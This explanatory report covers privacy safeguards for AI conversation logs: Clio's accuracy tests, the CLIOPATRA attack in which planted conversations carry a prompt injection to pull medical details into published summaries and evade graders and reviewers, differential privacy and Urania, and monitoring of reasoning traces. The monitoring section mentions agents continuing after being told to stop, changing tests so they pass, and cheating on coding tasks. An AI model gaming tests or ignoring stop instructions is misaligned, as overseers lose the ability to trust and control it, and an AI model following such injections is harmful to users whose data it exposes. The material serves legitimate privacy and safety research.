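To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about the material. They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of Clio's first-step descriptions accurate.

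These figures apply to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings, which the original paper didn't validate. Badly worded questions can also produce false findings. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in all of them. An operator studying its models' reasoning would mostly ask about behaviour, so the 94% is weak evidence of how accurate its results would be.

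Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade the privacy of data from 5,000 real conversations at three stages, with 5 as the most private score. About 10% of the raw conversations scored a 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the first-step descriptions. Almost all the group descriptions scored a 5, and the few others scored a 4.

The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but a 2% error rate is too high to reliably measure a leak rate of 1.5%. The number of groups also limits what the test can show. The researchers assumed about 100 conversations per group when they estimated Clio's cost, and at that size, 5,000 conversations would form about 50 groups. Even if the true failure rate were 6%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 50 groups.

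The test examples also covered a narrow kind of failure. The researchers made the bad ones by inserting invented private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless group descriptions. The test therefore showed that the grader could spot these insertions. The researchers didn't test whether it would notice an ordinary-looking description that reveals something to a reader who already knows some of the facts.

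### What a minimum group size can't do

A minimum group size hides each person among others. If Reyes is one of 50 people who ask about leave for dialysis, the group's description doesn't reveal which of them she is. But anyone who knows she is in the group learns from the description that she asked about dialysis leave, however large the group is.

Readers can sometimes work out a figure that Clio has withheld. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If the published results show 70% "low" and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

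A minimum group size also doesn't control the wording used to describe the groups that meet it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested what happens when those descriptions use users' own words. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted strings such as email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases at a rate of 60%. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples from it.

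Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their published description. But each description quoted only a small part of its group, so only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked and most of the artificial users were not exposed.

Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and ran pattern rules over the descriptions. No planted strings remained, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

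Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but the pattern rules probably removed most of the leaks. Only two of the original 52 groups were free of leaks, so at least 30 of the 32 remaining groups must have leaked before, assuming that both runs formed the same groups. A minimum group size doesn't change the text quoted in the remaining descriptions, so the pattern rules must have removed those leaks.

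The test was easy for the rules, which covered email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes and, by Mehta's account, strings that resembled the planted ones. It also counted only exact copies. Mehta accepts that pattern rules miss paraphrases and descriptions of a person, so they wouldn't remove "a baker in a small town who needs dialysis".

Clio describes its groups without quoting users, so it avoids the design that failed in this test. The result is more relevant to an operator that wants to illustrate findings with real extracts from a reasoning log.

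### Planting conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can influence Clio's descriptions by having their own conversations with the assistant. Suppose a colleague knows Reyes's age and gender and has noticed that she is always tired. The colleague wants to know why and suspects that she has asked an AI assistant about it.

The planted conversations resemble what the attacker already knows about the target, so Clio is likely to put them in the target's group. They also contain a prompt injection meant to make Clio's models include medical history in their descriptions. The attacker then searches the published groups for one that matches the target.

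The minimum group size can even help the attacker. If the minimum is 50 and the attacker plants 49 conversations, Clio publishes the group only if at least one more conversation joins it, and that conversation may well be the target's. Requiring the conversations to come from many accounts doesn't prevent this, because one attacker can open many accounts.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system rather than the live one. They built the copy using the prompts in Anthropic's paper and ran it on 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They added an invented medical conversation as the target and repeated the attack for 100 different targets.

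The study assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 diseases that included the target's. The attacker also knew which models Clio used and its minimum group size, and could read the published groups. If no group matched the target, the attacker could decline to answer.

| Models running the copy | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
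| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% in the paper's summary comes from the copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. In the copy that ran on Claude, which is the closest to the real system, the attacker named a disease for 17% of targets. That copy still differed from the original because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers used a newer model.

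A language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right disease for 22% of targets, so the attack on the Claude copy gave fewer correct answers than guessing. But every answer the attack gave was right, whereas someone who guesses doesn't know which guesses to trust. When the attacker also guessed the remaining cases, the success rate on the Claude copy rose to 34%, or 39% if another language model interpreted the published groups.

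The attack depends on Clio's first step leaving in some details about the target. Before any attack, Claude 3 Haiku kept the disease in 49% of its descriptions, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only 1.5% of first-step descriptions, but they were grading ordinary conversations. Their scale also measures how easily a text identifies someone, so a description that mentions a disease but no name can get the top privacy score.

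Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack outside medicine, on 100 programming requests that contained secret access keys, and recovered 56 of the keys from the Claude copy. These requests were unusually easy targets because each one asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

### Larger samples and the privacy grader

The attack becomes much less effective as the sample grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same group as the target's. Annamalai and colleagues measured this with an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one. On the Claude copy, the attacker named a disease for 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000.

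The answers were still all correct at 100,000, but they covered only two people (2% of 100 targets), so they are weak evidence of the attack's precision. The researchers consider even a few such leaks a serious breach because they think privacy has to hold for everyone in a dataset. For most users, the risk at that size would be small, but nobody can tell in advance whether they will be among those exposed.

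Clio's privacy grader didn't help. Across the four copies, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 groups. The grader passed all of them and gave 58% a 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader made no difference.

The grader's explanation was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the ages, genders and symptoms were common. A description such as "a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer" does fit thousands of people, but it reveals the diagnosis to anyone who knows which 47-year-old man wrote the conversation. The grader can't take this into account because it has no access to what the reader already knows.

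Human reviewers might notice a strange description, so Annamalai and colleagues also designed an attack that disguises the disease as part of a harmless request. On the Claude copy, the disguised attack worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the original attack. The researchers expect the disguised descriptions to get past human reviewers, but these figures don't measure whether they do.

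Annamalai and colleagues think similar systems at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are vulnerable too, although they didn't test them. OpenAI's would be harder to attack in this way because it assigns conversations to fixed categories, which leaves no free text for an attacker to manipulate. It also publishes figures only for groups of at least 100 users, but planted accounts could make a small group look large enough to publish.

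### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each research team's sample contained about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts in April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis. The researchers couldn't read any of the Claude conversations, so they first tested their questions on WildChat.

Anthropic's staff read every open-ended group before releasing it, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups for each research team. Anthropic then put the same data online for anyone to download.

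Before publication, Anthropic gave the groups to a team at Imperial College London and asked them to identify users. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with the offer of more. The team didn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive details of the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

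The Imperial team worked from Anthropic's threat model, a document that sets out which attacks a system should withstand. Under this strict model, attackers are assumed to know how Clio works, have the best available AI models, and be able to use anything the public could find. Its three tests for anonymous data come from the EDPB's draft guidelines.

Anthropic lists learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious medical condition, as a harm even if the published data never states the fact directly. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that an attack that reveals such a fact would violate users' privacy if it worked on the real system.

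They disagree about whether anyone could carry it out. Anthropic considers planted conversations in its threat model and calls the attack "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and pass automated and human review.

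Annamalai and colleagues had reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack's assumptions were realistic. In the NeurIPS 2026 version of their paper, they reply that the pilot makes the attack more realistic, because an outside researcher knows the study's design and the researcher's friends might too. Annamalai and colleagues also say that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to send Claude a very large number of conversations, possibly millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already do this.

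### Which assumptions decide the dispute

The Imperial audit can't settle the question because it didn't test the attack. The team received finished groups built from past conversations, so they couldn't plant any of their own. Their result is still good evidence that someone reading the published data would find it hard to identify a user.

Annamalai and colleagues make a strong point about what the attacker could know. Anthropic considers an outsider who plants conversations and a dishonest researcher who tries to manipulate the study's design, but only as separate people. A researcher who also planted conversations would know the question in advance and might know the dates. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so someone who knew the plan could perhaps have guessed when to start planting conversations.

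Random sampling is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose users had 100 million conversations during the period, a figure invented for this example. A sample of 250,000 would include one in every 400. An attacker would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to get about 49 into the sample, which seems possible with a network of automated accounts.

But the attacker can't increase the chance that the sample includes the target's conversation, which is also one in 400. In the tests on the local copy, the target's conversation was always included. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did on the Claude copy with 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be

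1/400 × 0.02 = 1 in 20,000

This is a rough illustration, because the 2% comes from two cases and Anthropic's real sample was larger. People who use Claude more would face a higher risk. If Reyes discussed her dialysis in 100 separate conversations, the sample would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

On these assumptions, Anthropic is probably right that the attack wasn't a practical threat to most people in the pilot. Annamalai and colleagues' concerns become more serious if future studies are narrower or repeated. Clio can select only the conversations on a particular topic, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections. A study of one week's conversations about kidney disease might include most of them, and the sample would be small enough for the attack to work more often. Repeated studies would also give an attacker more chances that a sample includes the target's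 conversation.

The same applies to a reasoning log. An operator that grouped the traces from one company's account might have only a few thousand, and might include them all. The attacker could be an employee with an ordinary login, and would probably already know a lot about the target.

Raising the minimum group size would force an attacker to plant more conversations but wouldn't prevent the attack. Human review may work better, particularly if reviewers look for signs of manipulation as well as names and addresses. Anthropic could also search for coordinated accounts before it takes a sample, since Clio's safety runs are designed to find them.

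Annamalai and colleagues don't think measures like these will be enough. They argue for differential privacy, whose limit on leakage holds even if an attacker controls every other conversation in the sample. Kairouz has an interest in that conclusion because he also helped design Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio.

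## What does differential privacy guarantee about published figures?

Differential privacy's limit on published results holds whatever the reader already knows, even if the reader is a neighbour who knows Dana Reyes's trade. But how strong the limit is depends on the operator's choices, and an operator can truthfully claim differential privacy while offering very little protection.

### The definition

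A mechanism is a procedure that takes a log and produces a partly random result, such as a noisy count. Two logs are adjacent if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a paper on summarising chatbot conversations, use the standard definition. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all adjacent logs *x* and *x*′ and every set of possible results E,

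Pr[M(*x*) ∈ E] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(*x*′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose all of Reyes's traces count as one record, and she fears a published result that would make her employer suspect she is ill. If that result has a 10% chance of appearing without her data, then with her data the chance is at most 27% when ε = 1 and δ = 0. With ε = 0.1 it is at most about 11%, and with ε = 5 it could be as high as 99%.

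The allowance δ lets a mechanism publish each user's full record with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. In a log of one million users, such a mechanism with a δ of 1 in 100,000 would expose ten people on average. An operator therefore needs a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

Near and Darais (2023) give the same warning in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft calls a δ of 1 in 100,000 reasonable in most cases, but only for restating guarantees from other versions of differential privacy, which don't allow this kind of failure.

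Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about Reyes that they could have drawn without her data. Published figures might show that most people on dialysis miss part of three working days a week. An employer who knows that Reyes is on dialysis could then estimate her absences, even if she had never used the assistant.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose an operator with one million users wants to publish how many of them have a trace that mentions dialysis. A classifier finds 412, including Reyes. Without Reyes, the count would be 411. The sensitivity of a figure, written Δ, is the most that one record can change it. Each user counts once, however many traces they have, so Δ = 1.

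The Laplace mechanism adds a random number *Z* to the count. The probability density of *Z* is

p(*z*) = (1/2*b*) e<sup>−|*z*|/*b*</sup>, where *b* = Δ/ε

The number *b* is called the scale, and a larger scale means more noise. The proof that this satisfies the definition is short. Let *f*(*x*) be the true count for log *x*, and let *y* be any value the operator might publish. The density of *y* is (1/2*b*) e<sup>−|*y* − *f*(*x*)|/*b*</sup> for log *x*, and the same expression with *f*(*x*′) for log *x*′. Dividing the first by the second gives

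e<sup>(|*y* − *f*(*x*′)| − |*y* − *f*(*x*)|)/*b*</sup>

By the triangle inequality, the difference between those two distances is at most |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e<sup>Δ/*b*</sup>, which equals e<sup>ε</sup>. Since this bound holds for every value *y*, it also holds for the total probability of any set of values E, with δ = 0.

The probability that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is e<sup>−*t*/*b*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *t* = *b* × ln 20, or about 3*b*. With Δ = 1 and ε = 1, the published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, so readers would probably see a number between 409 and 415. The classifier's mistakes could easily cause a larger error than the noise. If it missed 5% of the relevant users, the count would be about 20 too low before any noise was added.

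Counting traces is harder than counting users, because one person could have any number of traces. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that most mechanisms in the research literature need data with known bounds. The operator can create a bound by keeping at most ten traces per user, chosen at random. The sensitivity is then 10, and the 95% range grows from 3 to 30. A higher cap adds more noise, while a lower cap discards more traces from frequent users and makes the total too small.

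The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the group. An error of 3 hardly matters in a count of 20 million, but it makes a count of one useless. If the operator broke the dialysis figure down by town, the entry for Reyes's town could easily be −1 or 3. Changing negative figures to zero wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because this step uses only the noisy figures and not the log. But it would bias the results upwards. With ε = 1, a thousand towns where nobody had mentioned dialysis would appear to have a total of about 500 users who had.

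Near and Darais also warn that the list of categories can reveal information. If an operator publishes a noisy count for every illness that appears in its log, a very rare illness gets a row only because someone mentioned it. The row's presence reveals that mention, however much noise is added to the count. The operator can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and publishing every row, including those whose true count is zero.

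Alternatively, it can use partition selection, which publishes a term only if its noisy count passes a threshold. Liu, Cohen and colleagues use a formula that gives a threshold of 14 when each user contributes one term, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million. A term from only one user then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being published, while a term from 20 users is almost always published.

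### How repeated releases add up

Every release about the same people reveals a little more. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, so ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1. The total is often called the privacy budget.

If a daily dialysis count has ε = 1, the total ε over a year is 365 for someone whose traces are in the log every day. The probability of a result can then change by a factor of about 10<sup>158</sup>, which is no protection. The operator could keep the year's total to 1 by giving each day an ε of 1/365, but the 95% range would then be about 1,100, far too wide for a count of 412. With the same yearly total, monthly figures would have a range of about 36, and a single annual figure would have a range of 3.

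More careful accounting can give a lower total. Zero-concentrated differential privacy measures the loss with a different number, ρ. A release with a given ε costs at most ρ = ε²/2, the ρ values add up, and the operator can convert the total back with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

For 365 releases with ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total ε of 36.5. Adding the ρ values instead gives 1.825, which converts to a total ε of about 11 if δ is 1 in 100,000. For 365 releases with ε = 1, adding the ρ values still gives a total ε of about 274, so the guarantee for a daily figure with that little noise is too weak to be useful over a year.

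The budget also matters if outside researchers can send their own questions. Each answer uses up some of it, and once it is gone the system has to refuse further questions. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, calls this kind of system an interactive release and a one-off publication a static release. A static release has a further advantage for a reasoning log. Near and Darais note that the organisation can delete the original data once it has calculated the results, whereas a system that answers new questions has to keep the data.

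The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover figures that the operator publishes without noise. If a company blog gave the exact number of users who mentioned dialysis, publishing a noisy version elsewhere wouldn't make the exact number any safer to publish.

### One trace, one conversation or one user?

Differential privacy protects one record, and the operator decides what counts as a record. This choice is called the unit of privacy. In NIST's glossary, event-level privacy means that adjacent databases differ in one event, such as "a single transaction, or a single row". In a reasoning log, the event might be one trace. With user-level privacy, adjacent logs differ in all the data from one user.

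Suppose Reyes's dialysis comes up in 50 traces from ten conversations on eight days. Removing the traces one at a time takes 50 steps, and each step can multiply the probability of a result by up to e<sup>ε</sup>. The table shows the resulting limit if the operator chooses ε = 1 for each unit.

| What counts as one record | Records that mention her dialysis | ε for all of them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
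| One trace | 50 | 50 |
| One conversation | 10 | 10 |
| One user's traces from one day | 8 | 8 |
| All of one user's traces | 1 | 1 |

A published count shows the difference. Suppose the operator publishes the number of traces about dialysis for each business customer, with ε = 1 per trace. Reyes's employer knows of nobody else on dialysis, and reads that its staff produced 51 such traces. The noise is usually no more than 3, so the employer can be almost certain that the true number isn't zero. The operator has still kept its promise, because nobody can tell whether the log contains any particular one of those traces.

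Protecting a conversation is weaker than protecting a user, because people return to subjects that matter to them. A patient who needs treatment three times a week may mention it in many conversations. Near and Darais recommend user-level privacy as the default. They say that a daily limit on contributions protects what someone does on one day, but not what they do every day. In their example of taxi records, event-level privacy hides a single trip, but the published data can still reveal where a passenger lives.

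Even user-level privacy may not protect all the information about a person. If three colleagues ask the assistant how to cover Reyes's shifts during her dialysis, the traces belong to their accounts, so removing Reyes's account from the log would leave all three in place. Near and Darais discuss a similar case, an email in which one person describes another. They conclude that it is often unclear whose data a piece of text is, and that this makes it difficult and sometimes impossible to choose a unit of privacy for free text. A reasoning log has this problem throughout because the model writes about whoever comes up in the request.

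### Who adds the noise?

The examples so far use the central model, in which the operator holds the true data and adds noise to the results. According to a NIST blog post, this model needs the least noise of any arrangement but requires a trusted organisation to hold the data. In the local model, each device adds noise to its own answer before sending it, so users don't have to trust the operator with their true answers.

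The simplest local method is randomised response. Each device answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether its user has mentioned dialysis. It tells the truth with probability

*p* = e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

and gives the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it tells the truth about 73% of the time. A "yes" from Reyes's device is then e times as likely if she has mentioned dialysis as if she hasn't, which is exactly what the definition allows.

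The operator can correct for the false answers in total. If *n* devices send *Y* yeses, its estimate of the true number is

(*Y* − *n*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If nobody has mentioned dialysis, the operator should expect about 268,941 yeses from one million devices. If 400 users have mentioned it, the expected number rises by only 185. Chance can easily move the total by several hundred, so the operator can't detect a group of 400. The standard error of the estimate is √(*np*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1), or about 960. The 95% error is therefore about 1,900, compared with 3 in the central model.

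The local error grows with the square root of the number of users, while the central error stays the same. Local noise therefore works best for large services that want to know about common behaviour. With 100 million users, the error would be about 19,000 people, which is less than 0.02% of users.

Shuffling is a compromise in which an intermediary collects the devices' answers, removes anything that shows who sent them, and passes them on in random order. The operator sees only how many devices answered yes. Other people's random answers therefore help hide Reyes's, so each device can add much less noise.

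Suppose each of the million devices answers truthfully except about once in 9,000 times, when it answers by coin flip. About 110 devices will flip a coin, producing about 55 false yeses, so the operator subtracts 55 from the total. The actual number of false yeses varies by chance, but the result is within about 15 of the true count 95% of the time.

Reyes's protection depends on how much her yes changes the chance of a given total. The chances with and without her yes differ by more than a factor of e only if the number of false yeses falls to about 20 or rises to about 150, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The arrangement therefore gives an ε of about 1 with a δ of one in a million. If the intermediary told the operator who had sent each answer, ε would rise to about 10.

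| Who adds the noise | 95% error with a million users and ε = 1 | Whom the user has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | 3 | The operator, which sees the true data |
| Each device | About 1,900 | The software on the device |
| Each device, with shuffling | About 15 | The device's software, the intermediary and other users' devices |

Google and Apple have both used local noise. Google researchers described RAPPOR, a system based on randomised response that they had built into Chrome, in 2014, and Prochlo, a system with a shuffler, in 2017. Apple's documentation from 2017 gave an ε of 4 for its statistics on popular emoji and limited each device to one report a day. With an ε of 4, a report can be about 55 times as likely under one true answer as under another. Someone who sent a report every day for a month would reach a total ε of 120 under basic composition. These settings date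 from the early years of the technology, and both companies were looking for common answers among very large numbers of users.

Local noise serves little purpose for a hosted assistant, because the operator already has the readable trace. Local noise and shuffling could help if the model ran on the user's device and the operator wanted statistics without collecting the traces.

### How to read an operator's claim

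NIST published the final version of its differential privacy guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth said the changes from the draft made the language more precise and that the guidelines should help people understand what claims about differential privacy mean. He also said there is "no simple answer" to how much privacy an organisation should give up for useful results.

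The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, in which each layer depends on those below it. In the draft, ε is at the top and the unit of privacy is just beneath it. The middle layers cover whether the software adds the noise correctly, how accurate and unbiased the results are, and whether the data is secure. Security matters because the noise offers no protection if a thief copies the raw log. The bottom layers cover whom the design assumes people can trust and how much data the organisation collects.

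According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, but in experiments, values near the upper end don't always protect people. Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways. An ε of 2.5 per user is a stronger guarantee than an ε of 2.5 per trace. For someone with hundreds of traces, it could also be stronger than an ε of 1 per trace.

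An operator that advertises "differential privacy with ε = 1" has left out most of what a user needs to know. The claim also needs a unit of privacy, a value for δ and the period that the privacy budget covers. Even with these details, a user can't tell from the published figures alone whether the operator added the noise.

### Urania: summaries written from keywords

It is easy to add noise to a number but difficult to add it to a sentence. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said that formal guarantees were difficult to apply to such detailed text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues, all at Google, designed Urania to show that it could be done. Urania turns the conversations into counts, adds noise to the counts, and has a language model write the summaries from the noisy counts.

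Like Clio, Urania starts by briefly describing each conversation and converting the description into an embedding. It then uses a differentially private version of *k*-means to find cluster centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.

Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. It then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Finally, a language model writes a title and a short description for the group using only those keywords.

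The noise can be calculated because each conversation is limited to five keywords. One conversation can change at most five counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 5 and the noise on each count has a scale of about 5/ε. With ε = 1 for this step, each count would be within about 15 of the true count 95% of the time, or within about 3 with ε = 5.

The paper's main theorem gives the guarantee for the whole process. If finding the centres satisfies (ε<sub>c</sub>, δ<sub>c</sub>)-differential privacy, the group sizes use ε<sub>size</sub> and the keyword counts use ε<sub>hist</sub>, then the published summaries satisfy

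(ε<sub>c</sub> + ε<sub>size</sub> + ε<sub>hist</sub>, δ<sub>c</sub>)-differential privacy

By basic composition, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the losses from each step. The number of groups doesn't affect this total, because each conversation belongs to only one group and can't change the keyword counts of any other. Writing the summaries adds no privacy loss, since that step uses only the noisy results.

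The theorem assumes a fixed list of keywords. If the operator derives the list from the same conversations, that step adds its own privacy loss. Liu, Cohen and colleagues allowed an ε of 1 for it in their main tests, but they also tried a list from the public WildChat conversations, which adds no privacy loss.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model's ability to recognise private information. If the model picks a revealing keyword for Reyes's conversation, the noise still limits what that keyword can show about her. This is the main difference from Clio. Annamalai and colleagues contrast Urania's formal guarantee with the protections they defeated in their copy of Clio. An attacker could still plant conversations in Urania to distort the results, because the guarantee covers privacy, not accuracy.

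### What Urania's summaries lose

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code, so the researchers built a simplified version of Clio as a baseline. They extracted the topics from both systems' summaries and measured how many of the baseline's topics Urania also covered. The ε totals in the table include 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list, in addition to the values the researchers varied.

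| Researchers' name for the setting | ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has a total of 5, well above the 1 that Near and Darais describe as conservative, and it loses more than 90% of the topics. Lowering the total from 17 to 14 reduced the number of groups by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but reduced the coverage of topics by 36%. The researchers suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, although they couldn't tell which. At the strongest setting, only about 300 groups remained.

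The paper attributes the lost topics mainly to its clustering method, which finds fewer usable centres as ε falls and places many of them far from any conversation. A better method might lose fewer topics. The choice of keywords also affects coverage. With the same ε for the centres and counts, coverage rose from 46% to 59% when a language model, rather than a formula based on word frequency, proposed the keywords.

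Urania does much better on two other measures, but they are less informative. The average similarity between each Urania summary and the nearest baseline summary stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 at every setting, and was highest under the strongest privacy. This measure does not penalize missing topics, so 300 general summaries can score as well as 3,700 detailed ones. A language model also preferred Urania's summaries to the baseline's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both sets poorly when it scored them separately, with averages below 1.4 out of 5.

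In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The baseline placed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. They also expect human readers to notice the loss of detail more than the language model did. "Dialysis" would probably be missing from a list of 200 keywords too, so Reyes's conversation might end up in a group about health or employment. That would suit her, but it would be of little use to a researcher studying how patients use AI.

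Urania can describe a group of conversations that doesn't exist. If a centre has no conversations but random noise raises its count above the threshold, the software picks keywords at random and the model summarises them. Urania has to do this because skipping the group would reveal that it was empty.

### How well does Urania resist attack?

Liu, Cohen and colleagues also ran a small attack on both systems. They created sets of 100 artificial conversations on everyday subjects, and half the sets included one sensitive medical conversation. The attacker had to identify those sets by checking how closely any published summary resembled the medical conversation.

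The researchers measured success with the AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a set that includes the conversation above a set without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The attacker scored 0.58 against the baseline and 0.53 against Urania with ε = 21.

The paper presents this as evidence that Urania leaks less, but the difference is too small to show much. With 100 sets of each kind, an attacker who guesses at random would often score between about 0.42 and 0.58. The attack was also very simple, as the researchers acknowledge, and it didn't plant any conversations. Urania's theorem is better evidence, since it covers attacks that nobody has tried. At ε = 21, however, the theorem allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of more than a billion, which is too loose a limit to explain any protection Urania gives people at that setting.

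Urania's unit of privacy is one conversation. If Reyes discussed her dialysis in ten conversations, a total ε of 8 for each would become 80 for all ten. According to Liu, Cohen and colleagues, user-level protection is an open problem, and so is running Urania repeatedly as new conversations arrive. A long conversation can produce dozens of reasoning traces, so an operator applying Urania to a reasoning log would have to treat all the traces from a conversation as one record to keep even this per-conversation protection.

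## Can a monitor still catch misbehaviour in a protected log?

A differentially private summary can show that many people ask about medical leave, but an operator investigating misbehaviour usually has to find one particular trace. The operator's monitor must be able to interpret that trace and connect it to the model's actions and to earlier sessions. If something is wrong, the operator also needs to be able to identify the account.

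The connections between logged events matter because some attacks show up only across many requests, as Anthropic explained when it ended zero data retention. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. A monitor can recognise that only if it sees the events in order.

This kind of monitoring now covers customers' work as well as the developers' own. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all tool use by the version it offers to customers.

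### How much does the reasoning help?

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations measure how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. They come in three types:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the model's input or surroundings, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process evaluations** use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
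- **Outcome-property evaluations** use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict whether the model cheated.

The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, defines it as

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases passed)

A monitor that flags 90% of the traces with misbehaviour and passes 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every trace scores zero because it passes none of the harmless ones.

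As described earlier, monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than those with access only to actions and answers. OpenAI found that longer traces were easier to monitor, and that extra computing time helped a monitor more when it had access to the reasoning.

OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while it still had access to the original prompt, trace and answer. The model's reasoning in response gave monitors further evidence, although OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An operator that has deleted the original text can't use this method.

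In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these comparisons used redacted reasoning. They show what a monitor loses when it has no trace at all, and it should usually lose less with a redacted one. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can contain evidence for a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain the model's answer. An incomplete trace can therefore still be useful if the safeguard leaves that evidence in.

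### A record sent to the wrong address

If a coding agent writes "I'll change the test so that it passes", redaction leaves the sentence unchanged, because it contains no personal data. Redaction hinders a monitor more when the misbehaviour is mishandling someone's data, because the software deletes the evidence along with the data.

Suppose that Dana Reyes's kidney clinic uses an AI agent to send patients their records. A receptionist tells the agent to send Reyes's record to dana.reyes@example.com. The agent picks a similar address from the clinic's address book, which belongs to a stranger, and its trace reads:

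> I need to send Dana Reyes her treatment record. Her address is d.reyes@example.org. I'll attach the file and send it.

Nothing in the wording suggests a problem, so a monitor can find the mistake only by comparing the address in the trace with the one in the instruction.

| Version of the log | Address in the instruction | Address the agent used | What a monitor can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
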